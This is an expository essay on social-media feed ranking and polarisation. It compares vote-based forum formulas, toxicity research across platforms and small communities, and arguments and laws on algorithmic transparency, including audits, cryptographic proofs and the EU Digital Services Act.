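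The problem remains even if the same rule applies to both parties. If one party's leaders were ignoring court rulings, a warning about them might be both accurate and hostile, and a ranking that lowered hostile posts would make it harder to find. Stray's team says it wants to make political conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it. A classifier that can't tell a justified accusation from a baseless one will sometimes work against that aim.

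Engagement ranking is no more neutral than the alternatives, since a company's staff decide how much a reply or an angry reaction counts. The choice is therefore between different people's judgements. Bluesky lets users choose how their feeds are ranked, which respects their wishes but may do little for those who enjoy attacks on the other party. Such attacks stayed about as common as before in the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences.

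Another option is to let people on both sides vote, as Community Notes does. *Diverse Approval* borrowed this idea but replaced the votes with a language model's guesses about how people would vote. Real votes would give users more say, but a feed has to rank new posts before many people have seen them. A cause that matters only to a minority might also never win broad approval.

Platforms could also use rules that ignore a post's content. On Bluesky, popular posts from outside a user's network were consistently more toxic than posts from within it, peaking at 15.8% compared with 10.0%. Showing fewer posts from outside the network would therefore reduce toxicity without anyone having to define it, but would also make it harder for people with few followers to reach a wider audience.

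## How smaller forums differ, and whether they are less divisive

On many small forums, posts seldom spread beyond their intended group. Critics of large platforms cite such forums as evidence that online discussion stays civil when no algorithm makes posts go viral. One example is Front Porch Forum, a network of local message boards in Vermont whose members include nearly half the state's adults. The Hardwick Gazette (2024) quotes a Washington Post article which reports that debates there about Donald Trump and climate change appear alongside messages about lost rabbits, and that neighbours talk "generally without disparaging each other". VTDigger contrasts the forum with large platforms that make money from people's private information.

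A town message board differs from Facebook in much more than its ranking. It has few members, who joined for a shared purpose and may meet in person. Moderators check what they write, no post can reach a million strangers, and the order of the posts is easy to understand. Any of these differences could keep a forum civil, and so could the character of the people who choose to join.

### Ordering rules that fit on one line

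Some forums in this argument do rank their posts. Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and Reddit, a large site divided into topic communities called subreddits, both use votes. The programmer amix (2013), in *Hacker's news ranking algorithm*, gives a simplified version of the Hacker News rule:

score = (points − 1) ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

Subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote. A two-hour-old post with 101 points scores 100 ÷ 4^1.8, or about 8.2. A ten-hour-old post with 301 points scores 300 ÷ 12^1.8, or about 3.4, so the newer post ranks higher with about a third of the points. Hacker News's published code also raises the votes to the power 0.8, which lowers the scores to about 3.3 and 1.1 but doesn't change the order.

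*Deriving the Reddit Formula* sets out Reddit's older "hot" ranking:

score = sign × log₁₀(net votes) + (seconds ÷ 45,000)

Net votes are upvotes minus downvotes, and the sign is negative when there are more downvotes. The seconds are counted from a fixed moment in December 2005 to the time of posting, so newer posts start with higher scores. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times as many net votes to match the score of one posted 12.5 hours later. If the points in the Hacker News example were net votes on Reddit, the newer post would again rank first, with a score about 0.17 higher.

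Neither rule predicts how a particular person will react. Everyone who opens the Hacker News front page, or the same subreddit sorted by "hot", gets the same list.

The rules also treat arguments differently than an engagement-ranked feed does. On Reddit, a post with 500 upvotes and 450 downvotes has 50 net votes, so it ranks below an equally recent post with 60 upvotes and 5 downvotes. This lowers posts that split the audience, but it does little to lower an attack on Democrats in a subreddit full of Republicans, because few people there will downvote it.

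Hacker News also lowers a post's score for attracting too many comments. In its published code, a post with more than 20 comments and more comments than votes has its score multiplied by (votes ÷ comments)². If the two-hour-old post in the example had 202 comments, its score would drop to a quarter, about 2.1, and it would rank below the older post. X's formula, by contrast, adds points for every predicted reply.

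In *How Hacker News ranking really works*, Shirriff (2013) checked the published code against the live site by recording its top stories every minute for several days. The basic formula was mostly accurate, but the penalty for comments began at 40, not 20. An article about Chromebook laptops dropped from 5th place to 22nd as soon as it received its 40th comment. Shirriff estimated that penalties of some kind affected about 20% of front-page stories and 38% of those on the second page.

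According to Hacker News's FAQ, user flags, anti-abuse software, extra weightings for some accounts or sites, and moderators' decisions all affect how posts are ranked. A reader who knew only the formula would therefore often predict the front page wrongly. *How Hacker News stays interesting* (2019) credits moderation for the site's calm, even though its writer's own post had dropped down the page after drawing 211 comments and 173 points.

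Votes can also produce feedback, as engagement ranking does, because a post near the top gets more readers and so more votes. Even a simple public rule can therefore give a large audience to a post that was lucky early. Quality News' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News* proposes improving the site's formula with a measure called upvoteRate, which uses minute-by-minute records of stories' ranks and votes.

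Newer forums have adapted these rules. Lemmy is forum software that runs on many independent servers, which exchange posts. Lemmy's *about ranking* describes a formula that takes the logarithm of the votes, as Reddit does, and divides it by a power of the post's age, as Hacker News does. *How the Lobsters front page works* (Raykar, 2026) reports that Lobsters, a small computing forum, gives certain types of post a head start. Both publish their rules, but those rules still reflect people's choices about what to favour.

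### Hostility on platforms with and without ranking

If viral ranking were the main source of online hostility, discussions from before it existed should be much less hostile. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, using about 500 million comments from eight platforms. The oldest came from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web and had no engagement-ranked feed. A classifier estimated how likely readers were to find each comment rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the discussion, and the researchers counted comments scoring above 0.6 as toxic.

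The table shows the results for discussions of news.

| Platform | Period | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 2018–2022 | 2% |
| Facebook | 2009–2016 | 6% |
| Twitter | 2020–2022 | 7% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 7% |
| Reddit | 2018 | 9% |
| Usenet | 1992–2005 | 9% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 19% |

Usenet was slightly more toxic than Facebook, Twitter or YouTube. Voat, a small imitation of Reddit with almost no moderation, was the most toxic. Topics mattered at least as much as platforms. On Reddit, 1% of comments in the science community were toxic, compared with 9% in the news community, although both used votes to order posts. The science community is known for strict moderation, so the topic may not explain the whole difference.

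Avalle and colleagues found that longer conversations contained a larger share of toxic comments on every platform they studied, except in political discussion on Usenet. They could estimate the political leanings of some users on Facebook, Twitter and Gab, a small platform popular with the far right. Longer conversations there included people with more varied politics, and toxicity rose with that variety. Some small forums may therefore be calm because their members already agree.

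These figures measure what people wrote, whereas ranking mainly affects what people see. If Facebook's algorithm had shown each toxic comment to ten times as many readers, the 6% would have stayed the same. Moderators had presumably also deleted some of the worst comments before the researchers collected the data. The study is good evidence that people are rude to each other without an engagement-ranked feed, but it can't show how much such a feed adds to the rudeness readers encounter.

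Changes in behaviour on Reddit and Wikipedia also suggest that ranking does not fully explain toxicity online. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) examined nearly 500 million comments from the two sites in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*. Before 2013, users of both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. Wikipedia's editors do not discuss articles in an engagement-ranked feed, so if the two changes share a cause, it must be something else, perhaps wider politics or habits that people brought from other platforms.

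Newer services without engagement ranking have had similar problems. Mosleh and colleagues found that low-quality news did especially well on Mastodon. WhatsApp had to limit forwarding to slow the spread of chain messages.

### How Reddit divided without personal recommendations

Ranking might divide people into political camps even if it does not make them ruder. In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) looked for such division on Reddit because the site had made little use of personalised recommendations. They analysed 5.1 billion comments from 2005 to 2018 and placed about 10,000 subreddits on a left–right scale according to who commented in them. A subreddit counted as right-wing if its commenters resembled those of r/Conservative more than those of r/democrats.

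From 2012 to 2015, the average political comment appeared in a subreddit between 1.08 and 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. In November 2016, the month of the US presidential election, the average distance reached 1.86, and 24.8% of political comments were in far-left and far-right subreddits, up from 2.8% in January 2015. The whole shift came from the right, where the average distance grew from 2.12 to 3.55 in a year, while the left and centre hardly changed.

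Before 2016, only about 2% to 3% of Reddit users shifted towards the extremes by a standard deviation or more over twelve months, and even at its peak, in November 2016, the share was 11.3%. People new to Reddit or to its political communities wrote 38% of the political comments in 2016. If these newcomers had been only as polarised as the average user of 2015, the overall rise in polarisation would have been less than half as large.

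This is strong evidence that a site can separate into camps without predicting what each user wants, as Larooij and Törnberg also found on their simulated platform. It is weaker evidence that ranking played no part, because Reddit's votes still decided which posts rose within each subreddit, and many of the newcomers probably used Facebook, Twitter or YouTube as well. The study measures where people commented, so it can't show whether the two sides came to dislike each other more.

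### Size, shared purpose and strangers

Small communities are common even on large sites. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) found that subreddits averaged between about 3,100 and 4,100 active users from 2011 to 2020. Reddit grew enormously over that period by adding communities rather than enlarging existing ones. A few very large subreddits raise the average, and most are much smaller.

For *Why Do People Participate in Small Online Communities?*, Hwang and Foote (2021) interviewed 20 people from subreddits that had between 5 and 100 contributors a month for at least three years. The subreddits covered subjects such as a discontinued manga, an inactive band and a breakfast food. Participants described them as respectful and supportive, in contrast to the "toxic" internet elsewhere. Many had never noticed a moderator and did not know whether their subreddit had rules.

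Participants valued the narrow purpose of these subreddits, which attracted people who knew the subject and kept others away. They also thought that trolls and people seeking popularity had little to gain from such a small audience. Most did not credit friendship; they rarely looked at usernames, and members of nearly all the communities remained strangers. Shared purpose and limited reach therefore seem to matter more on these subreddits than repeated contact between people who know each other.

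People who have stayed in a community tend to speak well of it in interviews, and members of a subreddit about breakfast food have little to fight about. One participant recalled another small subreddit, created to mock a disabled social media personality, whose members got along well because they agreed about what to post. Members of a forum can have little conflict with each other and still be very cruel to outsiders.

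Repeated contact may matter more where people argue in public. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) found that toxic replies were more likely to come from people who had no connection to the original poster and few friends in common with them. Conversations among people who followed each other were less toxic. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) examined more than 85,300 conversations and found that, among those with at least one toxic tweet, the ones with more participants were more toxic. The paper suggests that visible conversations attract toxic replies, although toxic replies could also attract more participants.

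### What happens when a small forum grows

If small size keeps a forum civil, rapid growth should make it less civil. Reddit provided a test when it added certain subreddits to the list that every new user automatically followed. One of them, r/NotTheOnion, grew from about 240,000 subscribers to over 3 million in a year. Reddit's staff usually chose the subreddits, so the growth did not simply reflect a change already under way in the community.

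*Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) studied ten of these subreddits using more than 45 million comments. The average score of a comment (its upvotes minus its downvotes) fell by 0.35 in the first months, then rose to 0.30 above its earlier level over the following year. Complaints about bad posts became slightly less common. The subreddits' topics did not drift towards those of Reddit as a whole, but commenters concentrated on a smaller proportion of the posts.

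Moderation seems to have helped. In months when moderators deleted more than about 10% of comments, the average score was 0.61 higher, more than the initial drop. Deleting unpopular comments may explain part of this difference by removing low scores from the average.

The study did not measure hostility, and its subreddits covered subjects such as books, television and photographs of nature. Newcomers may also have voted for posts that older members disliked. Other research is mixed. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of the subreddit r/antiwork, cites work by Chan and colleagues showing that sudden growth can disrupt a community, and that small communities suffer more than large ones. A forum that depends on being small may therefore be fragile, but one with active moderators can sometimes grow without losing its character.

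### Front Porch Forum in Vermont

Front Porch Forum differs from large social media feeds in nearly all these ways. Members join the board for the place where they live or work and receive its posts in batches, from once a week to three times a day. Paid staff read every post before publication, which sets the network apart from forums that rely on volunteers. The batches also slow arguments, since an angry public reply has to wait for the next one.

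Stroud, Murray and Graham (2024) surveyed members of Front Porch Forum in February 2023. Respondents rated the forum and any other platforms they used from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Front Porch Forum | Nextdoor | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| People treat each other humanely | 4.07 | 3.03 | 2.41 |
| I feel safe | 4.05 | 3.04 | 2.46 |
| I am likely to interact with people unlike me | 3.36 | 3.01 | 2.77 |
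| I am likely to have thoughtful conversations | 3.11 | 2.59 | 2.63 |

Nextdoor also connects neighbours, so being local does not by itself explain the forum's high ratings. The forum's advantage was large for humane treatment but much smaller for thoughtful conversation, where it scored barely above the midpoint. Members seem to find it a pleasant place to deal with neighbours, and less often a place for serious debate.

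The 13,473 people who answered made up about 6% of the membership. The forum itself had invited them, and a third had donated to it. Only 8% were Republicans, a smaller share than in Vermont as a whole. Republicans rated the forum slightly lower than Democrats did, at 3.52 against 3.68 across all the statements, but still favourably. The ratings are opinions, and nobody compared the forum's posts with posts on Facebook.

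The survey's comparison of busier and quieter boards separates activity from some of the other differences, because the same company runs every board with the same staff review. The boards ranged from 31 posts a year to 17,657. After accounting for differences between members, Stroud and colleagues estimated an average rating of 3.55 on busier boards and 3.84 on quieter ones, but members of busier boards felt a stronger sense of community. If activity is a fair guide to size, growth seems to lower a forum's ratings somewhat even when its rules and moderation stay the same, though by far less than the gap between Front Porch Forum and Facebook.

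In an earlier survey, reported in Front Porch Forum's *new survey in vermont reveals more trust among neighbors* (2018), 78% of respondents said their neighbours trusted each other, while 38% of Americans said they trusted theirs. The company presents this as a sign that its members are unusually trusting. But the two questions differ, and people who already trust their neighbours may be more willing to join a forum with them.

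### Small or unranked forums that became extreme

Some small communities have promoted hatred. *To Act or React?* (2019) describes r/Physical_Removal, a subreddit that called for the physical removal of liberals from the United States. It continued to do so after the murder of Heather Heyer, who was protesting against a far-right rally in Charlottesville in 2017. Reddit banned it that August and banned r/incels, another hateful community, in November. Both had a shared purpose and their own moderators, but that purpose was hateful and the moderators did not stop members from pursuing it.

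Other banned communities moved to Voat, which was much smaller than Reddit. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* compared two of them before and after the move. The share of toxic comments rose from 21% to 30% in a conspiracy community and from 29% to 36% in one that mocked fat people. In these two communities, having a smaller audience did not make up for the loss of Reddit's rules and perhaps of less committed members.

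Toxicity can vary widely even without a ranked feed. Telegram channels deliver messages in the order their owners send them, yet Avalle and colleagues found that 12% of comments were toxic in eight channels they classed as conspiracy-related, six times the share in four news channels.

### Separating ranking from everything else

None of these forum studies isolates the effect of the ordering rule. In comparisons between platforms, the users, topics and moderators differ along with the ranking. Lin and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of growth, and the Vermont survey holds moderation fairly constant, but the ordering rule stayed the same in both studies, so neither can show its effect.

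The better evidence on ranking comes from the experiments on Facebook and Bluesky that randomly assigned people different feeds. They showed that ranking changes how much incivility or outrage people see, but they changed only the ranking. People still encountered strangers and national politics, and no staff read each post before it appeared.

A direct test would assign ranking rules to whole communities instead of individuals. From a pool of similar subreddits, a site like Reddit could randomly choose a few hundred to show posts newest first, leave the others on the usual ranking, and compare hostility in the two groups after a year. Everyone in a subreddit would see the same order, and people who post there would have time to adapt to it. The test would separate the effect of the ranking rule from the effects of the forum's size and topic, although the result would apply only to people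 who had chosen those subreddits.

### What large platforms could copy

A large platform could easily adopt the penalty for overheated discussions. X already predicts replies, so it could stop rewarding them once a post has far more replies than likes. But worthwhile discussions can trigger the same penalty. On Hacker News, an article that helped people obtain their health records dropped out of the top 60 when it reached 40 comments. The moderator dang has said that staff switch the penalty off for particularly substantive discussions, but this requires people with time to read them.

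Large platforms could give more space to communities with a narrow purpose, as Reddit did while it grew, or limit how far a post spreads beyond the group it came from. They could deliver replies in batches, as Front Porch Forum does, although a company that earns money from frequent visits has little reason to do so. A downvote would let users object to a post without promoting it, but in a politically one-sided community it would also make it easy for the majority to push opposing posts out of sight.

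Reading every post before publication is much harder to copy. A moderator who takes 20 seconds over each post can check 1,440 in an eight-hour day. At that rate, a platform with 100 million new posts a day would need about 69,000 moderators working each day, and posts about breaking news would be delayed until someone had read them. Software could do the first check, but it would lack knowledge of the town and the people involved.

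Other advantages of small forums disappear as soon as the audience grows. Trolls leave a subreddit with 50 readers alone because they would get so little attention there, and neighbours may restrain themselves because they will meet again. Members of a small forum can also be asked to discuss an unwelcome subject elsewhere, but a platform where a whole country discusses an election has to accommodate people who disagree and will never meet.

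## Arguments for and against compulsory openness

Users would find it hard to tell whether a large platform had adopted any of these rules or merely announced that it had. Supporters of compulsory openness want the law to give outsiders a way to check. Their proposals differ in what platforms would have to open to scrutiny and who could examine it.

### What each proposal could show

| Proposal | Who gets access | What it could show | What it could not show |
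|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the code | Everyone | Hand-written rules and the order of the steps | What a trained model has learned to favour |
| Publish ranking weights and goals | Everyone | Which reactions the company rewards | How many people see hostile posts as a result |
| Announce major changes | Everyone | When the feed changed | What the change did to users |
| Independent audits | An auditor with inside access | Whether the live system matches the company's description | Effects outside the auditor's brief |
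| Data for researchers | Approved researchers | What people saw and how they reacted | What they would have seen or felt under another ranking |
| Legal protection for outside audits | Researchers outside the company | What the feed delivers to volunteers and test accounts | What everyone else sees |
| Publish the platform's own experiments | Everyone | How a ranking change affected the users who got it | Answers to questions the company never tested |
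| Cryptographic proof | Anyone who receives the proof | Whether a particular model produced a particular score | Whether the model is fair or harmful |

In 2023, some people who read Twitter's newly published code said the company was pushing down tweets about Ukraine. NYU's CSMaP checked the code and found that the claim was false, apparently because those readers had misunderstood a part that dealt with Twitter's live audio rooms. The code could show whether Twitter had written such a rule, but not whether tweets about Ukraine reached fewer people than similar tweets, because a trained model can push a subject down without any rule. Answering that would require data on views, and only an experiment could show that the ranking was the cause.

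In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Narayanan argues that three things matter for understanding a ranking's effects. The first is how the company has configured it, including which signals it uses and how it defines engagement. The second is the trained models, which he thinks platforms generally can't release without violating users' privacy. The third is how users and the ranking influence each other over time, which takes extensive research to work out. Code contains little of this information. Even the ranking weights, the most useful item in Twitter's release, were not in its code, because the company adjusted them often and stored them separately. A law that required only code would not have covered them.

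The case for requiring companies to announce major feed changes comes largely from the dispute over Facebook's emergency measures in 2020. University College Dublin's *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024) describes Bagchi and colleagues' concern that a company can learn what researchers are looking for from the plans they register in advance, but doesn't have to announce that it has changed its feed. It is hard to decide which changes are major. X changed its weight on "not interested" four times in under four months, and announcing every change like that would make the important ones easy to miss. A law could instead require notice of changes with a large enough effect, such as any that moves a type of source's share of views by a tenth. Facebook's measures, which cut untrustworthy outlets' share by about 24%, would have met that threshold.

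Legal protection for outside audits would require the least of platforms. Their terms of service commonly forbid automated accounts and bulk collection of posts, so researchers who use these methods risk losing their accounts or being sued. Protection would remove that risk, and the company would have no say in which data the researchers collected. But it would not lower the price of the platform's own data. Twitter raised the price of large-scale access to about $500,000 a year in the same spring that it published its code, according to CSMaP.

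Platforms' own experiments can answer questions that outsiders can't, and companies have sometimes published unwelcome results. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* describes how Twitter released its study of political amplification and held an open contest to find bias in its photo-cropping software. The winning entry showed that the software favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces. But such research depends on the owner's goodwill, and under Musk the company fired its algorithmic transparency team. A company that is legally required to publish every result may stop testing whether its feed makes people hostile, so a law would probably have to order particular experiments as well as their publication.

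### Proving which algorithm ran

After X's August 2026 code release, Slashdot readers objected that outsiders could not confirm that X was running the published code. Musk responded by inviting outside reviewers. Cryptographers offer a different approach that would let users check for themselves while the company kept its model secret.

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang et al., 2023) presented the first such proof for a full-resolution image-recognition model. An April 2023 blog post by Kang and three co-authors, *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*, applied the method to the ranking model whose design Twitter had just published.

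The platform first publishes a fingerprint of its model, a short code calculated from all the numbers the model has learned. Changing any of those numbers would almost certainly change the fingerprint. When the platform scores a post, it gives the user the information that went into the model, the prediction that came out, and a proof that some hidden set of numbers, w, satisfies two conditions:

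fingerprint(w) = the published fingerprint

model(w, input) = the stated prediction

The user can check the proof without ever seeing w. In the Twitter example, checking took 8.4 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop.

Producing the proofs is much slower. With the same software, a laptop took about four seconds to produce one proof for a tiny model that reads handwritten digits. At that speed, proving the scores of the 500 or so posts on Facebook's shortlist would take about 33 minutes per visit, and real ranking models are far larger.

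Kang and his co-authors suggest spot checks to find out whether Twitter is suppressing particular posts. A user requests proofs of the scores for the posts in their feed and for one that seems to be missing. Suppose the posts in the feed have proven scores of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and a post about a strike, which the user expected to see, scores 0.28. The model would have placed it second, so something other than its score kept it out.

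That might be censorship, but it might also be a spam filter or a limit on posts by one author. The proof covers only the ranking model, and the blog post leaves the rest of the process to other cryptographic tools. The proof also takes its inputs as given, so a platform that wrongly marked an author as a spammer could still produce a valid one. A model that had learned to favour insults would also pass every check.

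*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial way to test what a model favours. The company publishes fingerprints of its training data and proves that training on those data produced the model. An outsider then sends a question as a program. The company runs the program on the hidden data and model, and returns the answer with a proof that it ran the program honestly.

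They tried this on a small recommender based on a Facebook design, using 900,188 film ratings by 6,040 people. One audit estimated where an item ranked among all the others, to see whether the system was suppressing it. The number of items to sample depends on the error the auditor will accept. The team's sample sizes match a standard formula for 90% confidence:

samples = ln(20) ÷ (2 × error²)

An audit accurate to within 5 percentage points takes 600 samples, which cost $0.42 to prove. Accuracy to within 1 point takes 14,979 samples, which cost $10.59. A more ambitious audit, which trained the model twice to see how changing its inputs or settings would alter its recommendations, cost $8,456.

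Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that this is less than 0.1% of the average cost of a large American company's financial audit. But the comparison makes the method look cheaper than it would be for a platform, because the model and data were so small. At the same cost per rating, proving that this model had trained on a billion reactions would cost about $4.7 million, and platforms use much larger models and retrain them. The system also can't detect manipulated data. If a network of fake accounts had liked thousands of posts before training, the proofs would still be valid.

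For now, cryptography is best suited to checking whether a company has secretly swapped or altered its model. This matters to people who think X favours its owner, but it has little to do with whether engagement ranking divides people.

### How openness might reduce polarisation

Openness can affect polarisation only if someone uses the information to alter what people see, and this changes how they feel about the other side.

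Users might act on the disclosed information themselves. The weights Twitter published in 2023 showed that "not interested" counted heavily, so Narayanan could advise people to spend a little time marking posts they disliked. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces a more direct approach, MySky, a Bluesky feed that shows users how it works and lets them change it. Relying on users works only if they want a less hostile feed and have somewhere to get one. Users who dislike X's weights can't take its published code elsewhere and keep their audience, because the people and posts stay on X. The stated preferences collected by Milli and colleagues also suggest that some users enjoy attacks on the other party.

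Researchers could use better data to find harms that browser extensions and test accounts miss, especially in phone apps. Their findings would reduce polarisation only if someone with control over the feed acted on them.

Regulators might be able to act on what disclosure reveals, if they have the legal power to order a change and know which change to order. Legal pressure can alter these products. DiResta and Kramer note that Meta had said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, yet it agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced almost all the US states' attorneys general. A regulator concerned with polarisation has fewer useful changes to order, because the best-tested remedies narrow the gap between the parties by only a point or two.

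A company might also change its ranking to avoid embarrassment, if bad publicity would hurt it more than the change would. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that exposure has this effect on companies that profit from people's behaviour. They cite data brokers, which trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls for transparency. They add that the public may only become more cynical if nothing changes after an exposure.

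Embarrassment can also lead a company to make the wrong change. Twitter deleted the party labels that caused a scandal in 2023, and so removed from its code a measurement that could have revealed bias.

The experiments on feeds can't show how often disclosure leads to a better ranking or less polarisation, because they changed what people saw, not how much the public knew. The history of the platforms' weights is ambiguous evidence. Twitter halved its weight on replies soon after publishing it in 2023, but platforms adjust their weights often, and nobody outside knows whether publicity was the reason. Facebook stopped counting angry reactions a year before Haugen's documents became public, so the leak can't have been the cause. X says it acted against ragebait in July 2026, a month before it published its current weights. It may have been improving its ranking before a release it had already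 promised, or the timing may be a coincidence.

Even a successful disclosure would probably have a small effect on polarisation. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 points. If disclosure had a one-in-five chance of persuading a platform to adopt a similar ranking, the expected reduction would be 0.3 points. A better argument for openness is that it would help outsiders find out whether ranking does the harm its critics allege, which is worth knowing even if it does not.

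### The platforms' own case

When Twitter published its code in 2023, it said it wanted to build trust and hoped that outsiders would find problems and suggest improvements. It promised to share more code, but only where this posed no significant risk to the company or its users.

*X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X as wanting people to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach". Shadowbanning means reducing the reach of someone's posts without telling them, and X's new tool for viewing the labels on an account directly addresses complaints about this practice. Keith Coleman, the company's vice-president of product, said that its engineers would consider code written by the public. Hutchinson reported in July that Musk said only "trust through total transparency" deserved belief.

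These arguments support openness but not compulsion. A company that opens its ranking voluntarily can hold back whatever it considers dangerous and change what it publishes as its system changes. A law may be slower to adapt. If legislators in 2023 had required platforms to list every hand-engineered feature, X could have complied in 2026 while disclosing almost nothing. But a voluntary release can lapse, as Twitter's did, and the public learns nothing from it about the companies that choose to publish less.

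### Manipulation by spammers and marketers

Anyone who knows the rules can try to exploit them. X published its weights on 13 August 2026, and by the end of the month Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, was explaining to musicians and marketers what the rules on video, replies and links meant for promoting their work. Antipov (2026), in the Russian article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), drew attention to an action that takes a spammer almost no effort.

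The weight on copying a link is less useful to a spammer than it sounds, because it applies to predicted reactions. Copying one's own link a thousand times adds nothing directly. The spammer would have to get the model to predict that ordinary users are likely to copy the link, perhaps by running many accounts that behave like those of ordinary users.

Honest authors may affect polarisation more than spammers do. If a politician's staff read that the ranking formula counts a reply as much as ten likes, they have a reason to write posts that start arguments. But authors can also learn this by watching which posts do well, as the Polish party that complained to Facebook apparently did without seeing the formula. Publishing the formula would help authors learn this faster and would inform people who don't study their own figures.

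Narayanan argues that the risk of gaming is no argument against transparency in principle, because platforms can detect manipulation and design rankings that resist it. He adds that this would be harder for Twitter after it had let so many engineers go. Community Notes supports his point. Anyone can read its scoring rule, but recruiting more supporters from one camp does little to help a partisan note. X's conduct also suggests that the risk from publishing weights is tolerable. It withheld them for security reasons in January 2026 and published them in August, while still hiding the exact cut-offs for violations. A law could similarly open the weights to everyone and the details of spam filters only to auditors.

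### Trade secrets and users' privacy

Many internet companies treat their ranking algorithms almost like state secrets (Robison, 2023, *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest'*). A company that has spent years improving its predictions can fairly object if the law makes it share them with competitors.

The force of the complaint depends on what the law would make platforms disclose. Narayanan points out that engagement-based recommenders follow a well-known template, so describing it gives away little. The trained model and the data behind it are more valuable. X has published its code under a licence that allows reuse, which suggests that it doesn't regard the code as its main advantage. A rival whose success depends more on its recommendations might lose more from disclosure.

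Users' privacy is a stronger reason to withhold the trained model and its data. In *ZKML*, a paper on faster zero-knowledge proofs, Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that companies can have legitimate reasons not to release a model. But privacy doesn't justify withholding everything. Ranking weights contain nobody's personal information, and neither does a statement that hostile posts made up 9% of views in March and 7% in April. Researchers who need individual records could work with them on a secure system and take away only the totals.

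### Government pressure on speech

An official who can see how a platform ranks political posts can more easily demand changes. A government might call its critics' posts divisive and press the company to rank them lower, and a company facing a fine might comply without a formal order. Ananny and Crawford also warn that full transparency can expose vulnerable groups to intimidation by the authorities.

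One reader on Slashdot made the opposite argument, that publishing the algorithm also exposes anything a government has forced the company to do. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of openness. If only a regulator can inspect the ranking, the public won't know what the regulator asked for. If the platform must publish its weights, its major changes and any official requests, improper pressure becomes harder to hide. A government could still press the company to change the training data, which would leave no readable rule.

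A law that requires a company to report how often it shows hostile posts also gives officials less power than one that requires it to show fewer of them. The distinction is imperfect because someone still has to define hostility, and a company may adjust its feed to improve the number it must report.

### Disclosures that nobody can interpret

Ananny and Crawford mainly argue that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it. Engineers with complete access sometimes can't explain what a trained model does, so a member of the public reading the same files has little chance of understanding it. The system also keeps changing, so even a complete disclosure describes it at only one moment. Ananny and Crawford also describe how an organisation can hide a damaging fact by releasing so much material that nobody finds it. They prefer to study how code, users and institutions affect one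 another.

The code Twitter released multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four, which many readers would wrongly take to mean two to four times the audience. As Narayanan explains, the effect on reach depends on the competing tweets and on how people then respond, and only Twitter could have measured it. If a subscriber's tweet scores 0.16 and the one above it scores 0.28, doubling the first to 0.32 moves it to the top. If the one above scores 0.40, the order stays the same.

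A law could avoid this problem by requiring platforms to report the measured effects of their ranking algorithms. For example, a platform might report that subscribers' tweets reached 30% more people than they would have without the boost. This would be easier to understand than code, but outsiders would need the method and data to check it.

*Transparent to whom* concludes that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience to check them. The Ukraine rumour supports this, because untrained readers spread a false claim and a specialist corrected it. Funding researchers and journalists may therefore improve accountability as much as releasing more code.

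### Audits paid for by the companies under audit

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it the following year. This problem is familiar in financial auditing, but financial auditors have detailed standards to apply. There is no agreed limit on how much a feed may amplify out-group hostility, so an auditor of a ranking algorithm has much more freedom to choose a test that the client will pass.

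Regulators could collect the fee from the platform and appoint the auditor themselves. They could also require auditors to publish their methods, so that researchers could repeat the tests with donated feeds. Appointing good auditors might still be difficult. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that the work requires rare expertise and tight security, and that there is often no third party that both the company and its users trust.

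Even unpaid researchers can lack full independence, as happened in 2020 when Meta limited what the academics working with it could test. For an audit to be independent, someone other than the platform has to choose both the auditor and the questions.

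## What transparency laws require and what they have produced

The European Union has the broadest law obliging platforms to explain their ranking and let others examine it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the platforms subject to these duties, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

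| Article | What the platform must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main criteria behind its ranking | Everyone |
| 34 and 35 | Assess the risks its service creates, and reduce them | Regulators, then everyone, with redactions |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Regulators, then everyone, with redactions |
| 38 | Offer a feed not based on profiling | Its users |
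| 40 | Provide data | Regulators and researchers |

### What each article requires

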